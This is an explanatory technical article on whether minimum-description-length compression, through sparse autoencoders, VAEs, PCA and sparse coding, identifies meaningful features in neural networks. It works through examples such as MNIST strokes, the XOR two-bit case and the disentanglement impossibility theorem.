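# Compression and feature learning in neural networks: when the shortest description misses the meaningful parts

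## Description length, features and functional units

A neural network, such as a language model or an image classifier, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network does well on examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, usually by splitting it into parts that a person can study one at a time. These parts are not marked in the network, and the obvious candidates, such as single neurons, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

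Many researchers look for better parts by way of compression. They search for a short description of the numbers inside the network and treat the pieces of that description as its parts. The principle behind the search is minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards as a general method for choosing between explanations of data. MDL minimises a total, however, and a total can be small without dividing in any useful way. ("Feature learning" here means acquiring separable, meaningful features, not the technical contrast with "lazy" training, in which a network's internal representations barely change.)

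### Bits, codes and models

A code assigns each possible message a string of 0s and 1s. The description length of a message is the number of bits in its string, once sender and receiver have agreed on the code. Good codes give short strings to likely messages. In the code that fits it best, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin takes 1 bit, an event with a one-in-eight chance takes 3 bits, and a near-certain event takes close to 0. The entropy is the average number of bits, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads one time in five has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, because tails, the more common outcome, takes much less than 1 bit.

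Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and any given code has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening it by more than 20 bits. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so a code designed for that ratio needs roughly 7,200 bits. These comparisons assume that the sender and receiver fix the code before they see the data, because afterwards they could choose a code that represents the entire coin-toss sequence as "1".

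Usually nobody knows the right probabilities in advance, so the sender has to transmit them too. A two-part code does this by sending a model first and then the data, encoded with the model's help. In Grünwald's example, the data are points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to send separately. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors, but its coefficients take many bits to describe. MDL selects the model H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the model and L(D|H) is the length of the data D given the model.

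The second term is straightforward. It is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the data, so a network that predicts the data well also compresses it well. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that, for a neural network, this term is the cross-entropy loss that training normally reduces.

L(H) depends on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. This problem is worse for networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that a code for the weights requires rounding them to some precision, and the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two terms. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same freedom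 in terms of probability, where choosing a prior distribution over weights determines how their length is measured. So every claim about "the shortest description" is relative to a code class, the set of codes or decoders that the search allows.

Rissanen also never offered MDL as a way to find the true causes of data. Grünwald reports that, in Rissanen's view, there are only models and data, and no "true state of nature" for a model to match. Grünwald himself takes a milder position and wants a method that would find the true distribution if it were among the candidates and there were plenty of data. Even that requirement concerns the distribution as a whole and doesn't specify how to divide it into parts.

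### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this word begins with S", and a common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space. The usual example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a point near the embedding of "queen".

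A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can filter out this interference as long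 as few features are active at once.

If features overlap in this way, reading off single neurons will not find them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo the overlap. An ordinary autoencoder, as *Position* (2025) recounts, compresses its input by forcing it through fewer numbers than it started with. An SAE goes the other way and rewrites the activation vector x with the help of a dictionary that usually has many more entries than x has dimensions:

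x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the amount of that direction in the current input, and b is a constant offset. The encoder computes the amounts with one layer of weights and sets any negative result to zero. The decoder only sums the directions, weighted by their amounts, and the offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the f's. The penalty drives most of the f's to zero on any one input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and L0 is the average number of latents active on an input.

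Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of all tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron in the layer responds similarly.

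A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be counted as compression even though its dictionary is bigger than the activations it describes. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the SAE as a two-part code, in which the decoder is the model and the latent values are the encoded data. Each active latent takes B bits for its value and log₂ D bits to identify which of the D dictionary entries it is. For a published SAE on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, D is 25,000, B is 7 and L0, the average number of active latents per token, is 65. This gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token, whereas sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

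They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, and give its description length as 13,993 bits. This appears to be a mistake, because 13,993 is the product of 7 and 1,999, while their formula adds the two, giving about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description after this correction. The comparison is loose in any case, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations while the alternatives lose nothing, and because the per-token figures omit the decoder. At 8 bits a number, a decoder of 25,000 × 768 numbers takes about 154 million bits, which the saving over raw activations offsets after about 39,000 tokens. The dictionary of all possible texts is so large that its savings could never offset its size.

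Bricken and colleagues had less success with a similar approach earlier. They tried to rank SAEs by the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, but the total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Some runs with hundreds of latents active per input scored better than much sparser ones, simply because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. The researchers went back to inspecting latents by hand, alongside several other measures.

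### Data, activations and weights

Those totals describe activations, but other researchers use the same term for compressing other things. Yang and colleagues criticize the literature for leaving it unclear whether these kinds of compression are aspects of one property or separate phenomena.

Donoway and colleagues compress the data that a network learns from, using a prequential code, which doesn't require sending a model. The sender and receiver start with identical networks and train them in step, and the number of bits needed for each new label depends on the current network's prediction. Donoway and colleagues state that these bits measure predictive compression, not semantic information or information about representations. A network could compress the data very well in this sense and still have an internal computation that nobody can break into parts.

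One can also compress the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a language model's weights into components that add up to the original, and train the components so that as few as possible matter on any given input. The method decomposes the weights that perform the computation, whereas an SAE decomposes the activations that result.

The levels have some mathematical connection. Yang and colleagues prove that a short code for the weights limits how far a network's learned mapping from inputs to representations can depend on the training inputs. But this inequality relates only the total code length to the total dependence, and doesn't show how either divides into parts.

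### What makes a part real

When a search for short descriptions produces a candidate part, researchers use at least three standards to decide whether the part is more than an artefact of the code.

A latent might match a factor that generated the data. If a program drew pictures by choosing a shape and a colour separately, then a latent that follows colour alone matches one of those factors. This standard is clear when the experimenter wrote the program, but much less clear for ordinary text, where nobody has a list of the factors. Ayonrinde and colleagues say they do not guarantee that SAE latents are the true generating factors.

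A part of a network might have a separate causal role, so that removing or changing it alters one identifiable piece of behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Such a part is a functional unit. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that the network does not use. They therefore set the Arabic latent to zero, and the network's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a network has separable functional units only if it is modular, meaning that distinct parts do different things on different inputs. They assume that typical networks are modular, but concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

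Another standard is whether a person can label the latent. This is the easiest standard to apply, and researchers now often use a language model instead of a person to write a label from examples and then predict where else the latent will be active.

The standards can disagree, as in a calculation by Bricken and colleagues where a unit with an obvious causal role doesn't match any one factor. A network has a single on-off neuron, and its data contains four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the network predicts that kind's token perfectly but otherwise has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of 1.19 bits. If the neuron responds to two kinds, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens and the loss is 1 bit, so the mixed neuron gives the shorter description of the data.

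A latent's label may also fail to predict its causal effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied latents from Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent is active on the word "primary" and would naturally be labelled that way, yet turning it up had no visible effect on the model's writing until, at high strength, the output collapsed into "school school school". Another, associated with "hair", scored zero on their test of whether a latent detects its word in the input, but turning it up produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Latents rarely scored high on both this input test and their output test. The output test measures only whether a latent directly promotes its own words, so the "primary" latent may still be useful to later layers.

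Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ranked 90 whole SAEs by how well a language model could label their latents, and again by how well those latents steered the output. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means the two rankings put a random pair of SAEs in the same order roughly 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers kept only the latents with the largest effect on the next token.

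### Two bits, two descriptions

A four-row table can show the basic reason why description length alone cannot identify the parts. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let "A xor B" be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | A xor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

One can transmit each row as (A, B) or as (A, A xor B). Both codes take 2 bits, and the receiver of the second can recover B by comparing the two bits. Requiring the bits to be independent does not favour either code, because A xor B is itself a fair bit that is independent of A. More data does not help either, since the two codes stay equal in length however many rows the sender transmits. If A is "the shape is a square" and B is "the colour is red", the second code consists of shape and an odd property true of red circles and blue squares, and description length gives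 no reason to prefer the sensible pair of shape and colour.

Networks have their own version of this. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and obtain an identical model whose individual coordinates are completely different. (Rotating continuous factors is a special case.)

Choosing between the two codes requires a criterion other than the length of the encoded data. One possibility is the length of the decoder. If the receiver wants A and B, decoding (A, A xor B) takes an extra xor operation, which a two-part code includes in the total description length. But which code needs the extra operation depends on the form in which the data was recorded. If the instrument had recorded A and A xor B instead, the code (A, B) would need it.

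Restricting the code class can also determine which features are chosen. Suppose a network stores the two bits by adding a direction v when A is 1 and a direction w when B is 1. An SAE decoder can only add its latents' contributions. It can reproduce all four activation vectors if its latents are A and B, but not if they are A and A xor B, because B equals A + (A xor B) − 2 × A × (A xor B) and the decoder cannot compute the product. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend such restrictions by arguing that people need to understand each latent by itself, a requirement they call independent additivity.

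The restriction then shapes what the search can find. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a code that switches dictionary entries on in fixed blocks. Identifying 32 active entries among 4,000 takes about 265 bits if any combination is possible, but about 64 bits if the entries come in 1,000 blocks of four and eight blocks are active. In the paper's measurements, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four entries. Switching from the ordinary code to the block code changes the natural unit for the same activations from a single direction to a small group of directions.

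A causal test instead examines how the network uses the bits. If one output depends on B alone, interfering with the network's record of B should change that output and no other. A second network given the same data might compute A xor B early on and use only that result. The right parts would then differ between the two networks, even though the data and their description length were the same. Some networks may have no separate part for either B or A xor B.

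There is also a good case for expecting compression to work, because reusable parts make descriptions shorter. In Grünwald's example, English text takes far fewer bits once the sender has described a grammar, because each rule is stated only once and then saves a little in every sentence. If the world contains parts that recur in many combinations, there is reason to expect a search for short descriptions to find them.

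Fair bits are also the least favourable case for this view. Suppose A and B are still independent, but each is 1 only a tenth of the time, and each coordinate has its own code. The pair (A, B) then takes 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94 bits. A xor B is 1 in 18% of cases and takes 0.68 bits, so the scrambled pair takes 1.15. The original factors therefore give the shorter description, and designers of SAEs hope to find rare, independent factors inside networks. This advantage depends on coding each coordinate separately, because a single code for the whole pair takes 0.94 bits for either version.

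## Handwritten digits: a case where the shortest description finds strokes

Researchers were looking for features in short descriptions long before sparse autoencoders. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on the relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network had to answer questions such as who someone's aunt is, and it had only six units to represent each person. Some of these units came to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input didn't include this information.

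Derthick (1991), in *A Minimal Encoding Approach to Feature Discovery*, returned to this data with a method that rewards simple features. He wanted features that people could understand so that he could add them to Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge. The method found cleaner and more intuitive features on the family trees. Derthick still had doubts about its usefulness, because even features that met his simplicity criteria were hard to interpret when nobody knew the right answer in advance. The right answer is known for family trees, since generation and nationality are obvious ways to sort relatives.

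Short descriptions also don't have to be sparse. In *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton gave each unit of a network a position in an imaginary space and used MDL to train the units so that their activities formed a bump of a standard shape. Many units are active at once, but the position of the bump's centre is enough to describe all their activities in few bits.

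### A bounce at the right number

Anyone who trains a sparse dictionary has to choose its size. A dictionary that is too small misses features, and one that is too large may split a feature into several. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic, suggested that researchers could use description length to choose the size, and might even define features as "the simplest factorization of the activations".

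The researchers tested this on synthetic data. They generated sparse vectors, with only a few non-zero entries, and projected them at random into 32 dimensions. They tried to recover the original entries using dictionaries of different sizes and different penalties on activity. For each result, they used histograms of the numbers in the dictionary and in the sparse code to estimate how many bits each would take, then added the two estimates. A bigger dictionary takes more bits but can make the code sparser, so the total may fall and then rise as the dictionary grows.

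On a plot of error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the true number of factors. The best trade-offs all came from dictionaries of the correct size, which also matched the true directions most closely. The data suited the method because the researchers had built it as a sparse sum of fixed directions. Anthropic wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The totals that Bricken and colleagues computed for a language model later that year gave no such evidence.

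### Choosing an autoencoder by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for choosing among SAEs. They were responding to a problem with sparsity as a goal. If two SAEs are equally accurate and the one with the lower L0 always wins, the choice drifts towards ever larger dictionaries, and ends with one entry for every input and an L0 of 1. Their procedure replaces L0 with bits:

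1. Fix the largest acceptable error. This can be the squared error of the reconstruction, or the loss of a language model when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and different values of L0, and keep those within the tolerance.
3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely until the error leaves the tolerance, which shows how much precision the values need.
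4. For each latent, compute the entropy of its rounded values over the dataset, then add up the entropies of all the latents.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, each active on 1% of inputs, and an active latent has one of 32 equally likely values. Encoding whether a latent is active takes 0.081 bits on average. Encoding its value takes 5 bits, but only 1% of the time, which adds 0.05 bits on average. All 1,000 latents therefore take about 131 bits per input.

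Ayonrinde and colleagues applied a simpler upper bound on this length, L0 × (B + log₂ D), to GPT-2. In the example, it gives 10 × (5 + 10), or about 150 bits. The bound is higher mainly because listing the ten active latents one by one also transmits their order, which the receiver doesn't need.

Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent, so the formula penalises width only mildly. The GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. A dictionary of 50,000 would give a shorter description if it lowered that average to 62.

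### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full procedure on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The SAEs appear to take the images as input, not the activations of a network trained on them. The researchers trained most of the SAEs for more than 1,000 passes through the data and aimed for a mean squared error of 0.015 on test images. About 5 bits per active value was enough, because rounding to that precision changed the error by around 0.0001, roughly as much as the error varied between SAEs.

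Narrow dictionaries needed many active latents per image, and most of the bits encoded the latents' values. These latents looked like small pieces of digits or, in the densest codes, like diffuse patterns spread over the image. Very wide dictionaries needed few active latents but used more bits to identify them, and their latents looked like complete digits copied from the dataset. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like longer line segments, or pen strokes, that could belong to several digits.

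This result fits the idea that reusable parts make descriptions shorter. A vertical stroke can be part of a 1, a 4 or a 9, so a dictionary of strokes can describe digits that were not in the training data. Images of digits also suit an SAE's decoder unusually well, because a digit is roughly the sum of its strokes.

However, the length per image does not fully explain why strokes give the shortest description. Suppose every image consisted of exactly three equally dark strokes from a set of 100. An efficient code would take 17.3 bits to identify one of the 161,700 possible combinations, whether the dictionary held 100 strokes or 161,700 finished images. Strokes would save bits in the dictionary itself, which would be about 1,600 times smaller. Yet Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their totals, on the grounds that the sender transmits it only once and its share per item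 shrinks as the dataset grows.

In the MNIST experiment, the error tolerance partly makes up for this omission because it applies to test images. A dictionary that stored all 60,000 training images could identify any of them in 16 bits, but a new digit would match none of them exactly, so the SAE would have to combine several entries to get within the tolerance. Counting the dictionary's bits would also move the minimum towards narrower SAEs. Each entry has 784 numbers, one per pixel, and takes 3,920 bits at 5 bits per number, so every thousand entries would add about 65 bits per image when spread over 60,000 images.

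The omission matters more for the GPT-2 comparison. The dictionary of all possible 128-token texts loses to the SAE because its figure of about 2,006 bits assumes an equally long code for every text, including gibberish. The full procedure uses entropies, which assume shorter codes for likely texts. If a language model can predict text at about 5 bits per token, roughly GPT-2's level, identifying a whole text takes around 640 bits. The dictionary would then need far fewer bits than the SAE, and its impossible size would be the only reason to reject it.

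### Are the strokes real parts?

The evidence that these latents are meaningful is that they look like pen strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues show a random sample of latents from each kind of SAE, from frequently active to rare, and the difference between the kinds is easy to see. They do not compare the latents with recorded pen movements or ask people to label them without knowing which SAE they came from. If the SAEs described the images directly, a causal test was also impossible, because there was no network whose behaviour the latents could change. As with Derthick's family trees, people already know what the parts of a handwritten digit should be.

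An earlier experiment did examine networks trained to recognize the digits, and it found no strokes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes dictionary learning on the activations of small MNIST classifiers, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The researchers thought they might see edges, lines or loops that could be combined, but the features looked like templates for whole digits, often with several for different ways of drawing the same digit.

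There was some causal evidence for these templates. When the researchers multiplied a "0" template's direction by the network's output weights, they found that it raised the probability of the answer "0", though they did not report switching templates off. The other evidence was weaker. The researchers had hoped to find an "elbow", a point beyond which more features or more activity would add little accuracy, but found none. Accurate reconstruction required either a dictionary about as large as the dataset or many active features per image. Anthropic conceded that the templates might just be clusters of similar images.

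The two results are compatible because one set of dictionaries describes pictures and the other describes what classifiers compute from them. Anthropic's researchers also did not choose their dictionaries by description length, and the sparsest SAEs in the later experiment produced whole digits too. But together the results give reason not to assume that a classifier uses strokes just because strokes compress its input well. A classifier has to identify the digit, and matching whole templates may be a good way for a small network to do that.

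### Why the parts must add up

Ayonrinde and colleagues do not claim that the shortest possible description is the most interpretable one. They require independent additivity as well, which means that the explanation of several active latents is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Their example is the phrase "big blue bouncy ball", in which each word adds a meaning that a reader can understand on its own. If latents lacked this property, a person would have to study them in combination. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, not counting larger groups.

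An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement. A more powerful, nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of one number in its code could depend on all the others, so reading the numbers one at a time would explain little.

The original text is a good example of such a code. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), which studies how to store activations for SAE training, notes that a token of text takes two bytes while its activation vector can take several kilobytes. Anyone with the text and the network can recompute the activations exactly. For GPT-2, this code takes 16 bits per token, compared with the SAE's 1,405. The receiver also needs the network, which in its smallest version has about 124 million weights, or roughly 4 billion bits at full precision. Even with the network included, this code becomes shorter than the SAE's after fewer than 3 million tokens, and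 Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. The text and network together describe the activations briefly and exactly, but they don't explain them, because the decoder is the network researchers want to understand.

So the shortest description is readable largely because independent additivity is required. This requirement is reasonable, but it is weaker than it may appear. An SAE's decoder adds its latents' vectors together, but the network's later layers are nonlinear, so changing two latents together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that one can understand an intervention on a single latent without understanding the others. That is true for the reconstructed activations, but it may not be true for the network's output.

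They also take additivity to imply that the description length of a set of latents is the sum of the lengths for each one. This is a separate choice about the code, because a decoder can add up contributions even if the sender uses a joint code for latents that often occur together, and a joint code can be shorter. Their proposal for tree-shaped dictionaries relies on such a code, since the sender describes a specific latent such as "bird" only when the more general "animal" is active.

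### Tests on larger networks

No one seems to have published a run of the full procedure on a language model. The GPT-2 figures come from applying the simple formula to one existing SAE, not from comparing trained SAEs at equal error.

*Structuring Sparsity*, which compares single directions with small blocks of directions, is probably the closest test on a larger network. It uses activations from DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels. It improves on the MNIST experiment by counting both a share of the dictionary and the bits needed to correct the remaining error, and by justifying its error tolerance. The researchers degraded the activations step by step and measured how well a simple classifier could still use them. Performance on classification and object outlining hardly dropped as long as the activations kept about 80% of their original variance, but estimating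 depth required about 90%. They therefore compared description lengths at errors of 20% and 10%.

Some evidence beyond visual inspection also suggests that the blocks correspond to something. When the researchers allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used only about three on average, in line with the block sizes that gave the shortest descriptions. They also rendered 12 three-dimensional models under a moving artificial sun, and the strength of one block followed the brightness of the scene. Brightness is a known factor, and the MNIST strokes have no such factor to be compared with. But the experiment used description length to choose block size, and did not test whether, among ordinary SAEs of equal accuracy, the one with the shortest description has the most meaningful latents.

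*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026), a paper sceptical of compression, offers some evidence on that question. It proves that a tighter limit on error or on the number of active latents never reduces mixing in the best SAE that meets the limits, and may increase it. The paper also compares pairs of published SAEs for Google's Gemma models in which one SAE was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and better on at least one of the two. The better SAE's latents were easier for a language model to label 89% of the time.

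Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the labelling score is unreliable, because it moves in the opposite direction from their theory. One could also take the result as mild support for compression. The theorem concerns the best possible SAE under each pair of limits, so it does not determine which of two trained SAEs will have cleaner latents, and one may have trained better. Neither reading is much evidence for or against MDL in particular, because the researchers count active latents but not the bits needed to identify them.

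Even with a reliable way to choose the dictionary size and L0, we would not know which dictionary of that size to believe. *How Small Can We Go?* changed a single number in the stored activations for 20 million tokens by the smallest amount its format allows, then retrained the SAE and counted how many of the original latents had a close match in the new one. Two latents matched if their activity over the same tokens had a correlation above 0.9. Almost any change to the stored data affected the count, and for small changes, the size of the change had only a weak effect. Two such SAEs can have nearly the same width, error and L0, and therefore nearly the same description length, but disagree about some of the parts.

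## Image factors: short codes whose coordinates mix several properties

Pictures drawn by a program come with a list of their true features, which we don't have when two retrained SAEs find different parts. In dSprites, a standard dataset of this kind, each picture shows one simple figure, and the program sets five factors: shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. A variant adds a random colour. Researchers call a code for these pictures disentangled if each of its numbers follows only one factor. In the late 2010s, they mostly tried to get such codes by training networks to compress the pictures.

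### A charge in bits for the code

The usual network was the variational autoencoder (VAE). Like an ordinary autoencoder, it squeezes a picture into a few numbers, here called coordinates, but it transmits them imprecisely. For each picture, the encoder gives every coordinate a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian distribution (bell curve) with that mean and spread. Training minimises

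reconstruction error + β × (charge for the coordinates)

where each coordinate adds ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) / ln 2 bits to the charge. This is the average cost of sending the draw when sender and receiver have agreed on a code for a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 tells the decoder nothing and costs nothing. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it costs about 3.3 bits.

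If β is 1 and the error is also measured in bits, the sum is the description length of the picture, not counting the decoder. The β-VAE usually sets β above 1, which increases the penalty on each bit of the code. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), well-chosen values of β give more disentangled codes, though often less faithful pictures.

### Rotating two Gaussian factors

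Suppose that size a and horizontal position b are independent, and that each follows a standard Gaussian. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The joint probability density of a and b depends only on a² + b², which equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. Rounded to the nearest 0.01, each of the four numbers takes about 8.7 bits, so either pair takes about 17.4. But u is high for shapes that are both large and far to the right, and neither u nor v gives the size by itself. Coding each coordinate separately was enough to favour the original factors when they were rare and on-off, but not when they are Gaussians of equal variance.

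Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove the same for the VAE's ideal objective in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. If the encoder rotates the coordinates and the decoder rotates them back, neither the reconstruction error nor the KL penalty changes. In their example, a code for faces has separate coordinates for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first coordinate is 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. The decoder can redraw the face just as well, but the coordinate no longer represents a single property.

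### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the argument beyond Gaussians. Their theorem assumes at least two factors, with a joint density that is the product of the separate densities. The learner sees only the pictures, and the theorem puts no restriction on how the factors produce them. The proof mixes the factors in four steps:

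1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate, so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the original factors, but changing any one original factor changes every new coordinate. A decoder that first reverses the mixing produces the same distribution of pictures. A learner trained only on pictures therefore can't tell the two versions apart. If its code separates the factors of one version, it mixes those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

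The theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real ones may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. The theorem also ignores the length of the decoder's description. For non-Gaussian factors, the four steps bend the space as well as rotating it, so the decoder for the mixed version may be more complicated. A two-part code that included the decoder might then be shorter with the original factors, but VAE training does not count the decoder's length.

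### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods of the time. They trained six variants of the VAE at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds each, on seven datasets, for a total of more than 12,000 models. All had the same architecture and ten coordinates. They then used the true factors to score each model's disentanglement in six ways.

The choice of variant explained 37% of the variation in scores, on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the researchers attributed the rest to the random seed. A model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

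They also tested whether the reconstruction error, the length of the code, the total objective or a measure of dependence between coordinates could pick out the good models without knowledge of the factors. Some of these correlated with the disentanglement scores on some datasets, but not consistently. This is fairly direct evidence against using description length to find separated factors, since the total objective is the description length excluding the bits needed to describe the decoder.

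Reusing settings that worked well on a dataset with known factors helped only a little. Models with reused settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59% of the time on the same disentanglement score, compared with 81% when the settings came from the same dataset.

These results come from 2018 methods tested on small, mostly artificial images, and researchers soon found a better way to choose models. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) compares models that differ only in their random seed and favors those whose codes resemble the others', ignoring the order and sign of the coordinates. Across 5,400 models and three datasets, this often ranked models more accurately than scores that use the true factors. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) states the underlying assumption that models that separate the factors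 learn similar codes, while models that mix them do so in different ways. The method relies on agreement between runs, not on code length, and would fail if training repeatedly produced the same mixed code.

### Why VAEs separate factors at all

VAEs separate factors more often than chance, which they shouldn't if rotating the coordinates leaves the ideal objective unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues trace this to a shortcut in the encoder. For convenience, designers give each coordinate independent noise, so the encoder can't represent noise that is correlated between coordinates.

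In their worked example, a decoder turns two coordinates, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared error from noise is 50 times the variance of the noise in x plus 3 times the variance of the noise in y, so x should be sent more precisely than y. After a 45-degree rotation, the multipliers are 30.5 and 22.5, so both coordinates need precision. For a fixed number of bits, the smallest possible error is proportional to the square root of the product of the multipliers, which is √150, or about 12, before the rotation and √686, or about 26, after it. To match the original error, the rotated code would need about 1.1 more bits per picture.

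So restricting the code to independent noise does favour one alignment. When Rolínek and colleagues allowed correlated noise, the average disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with no penalty on its code. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, found a similar drop when they gave a β-VAE a more flexible encoder. One of their scores fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. An encoder that allows correlated noise can still use independent noise, so its shortest description is at least as short as before, even though the factors became harder to find.

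The code favours directions that affect the pixels by different amounts, whether or not those directions are meaningful. If two factors affect the pixels equally and independently, the code again has no preference between the factors and mixtures of them. Compressing harder doesn't necessarily help. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that changing β in a linear model had no effect on the directions found. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) describes a way to turn the preference against the factors by altering each picture very slightly, so that the directions of greatest local variation no longer line up with them.

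### Principal components and sparse coding

In that linear model, the directions were those of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. No linear code with the same number of coordinates has a smaller squared error. If this kind of compression were enough to find parts, PCA should find them in photographs.

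*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) shows that principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't isolate the edges in natural images. The principal components of small patches of natural scenes are patterns spread over the whole patch. The components look identical when the patches are replaced with ones that have the same amount of each spatial frequency but random phases, even though these no longer contain proper edges. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, so it can't distinguish photographs from structured noise with the same correlations.

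Like an SAE, their alternative represents each input as a weighted sum of elements and minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the weights, such as the sum of log(1 + a²) over the weights a (omitting scaling constants). They trained 192 elements on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After training, most elements looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and width. They resemble the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. The average entropy of a weight fell to 4.0 bits, from 4.6 with the random initial elements.

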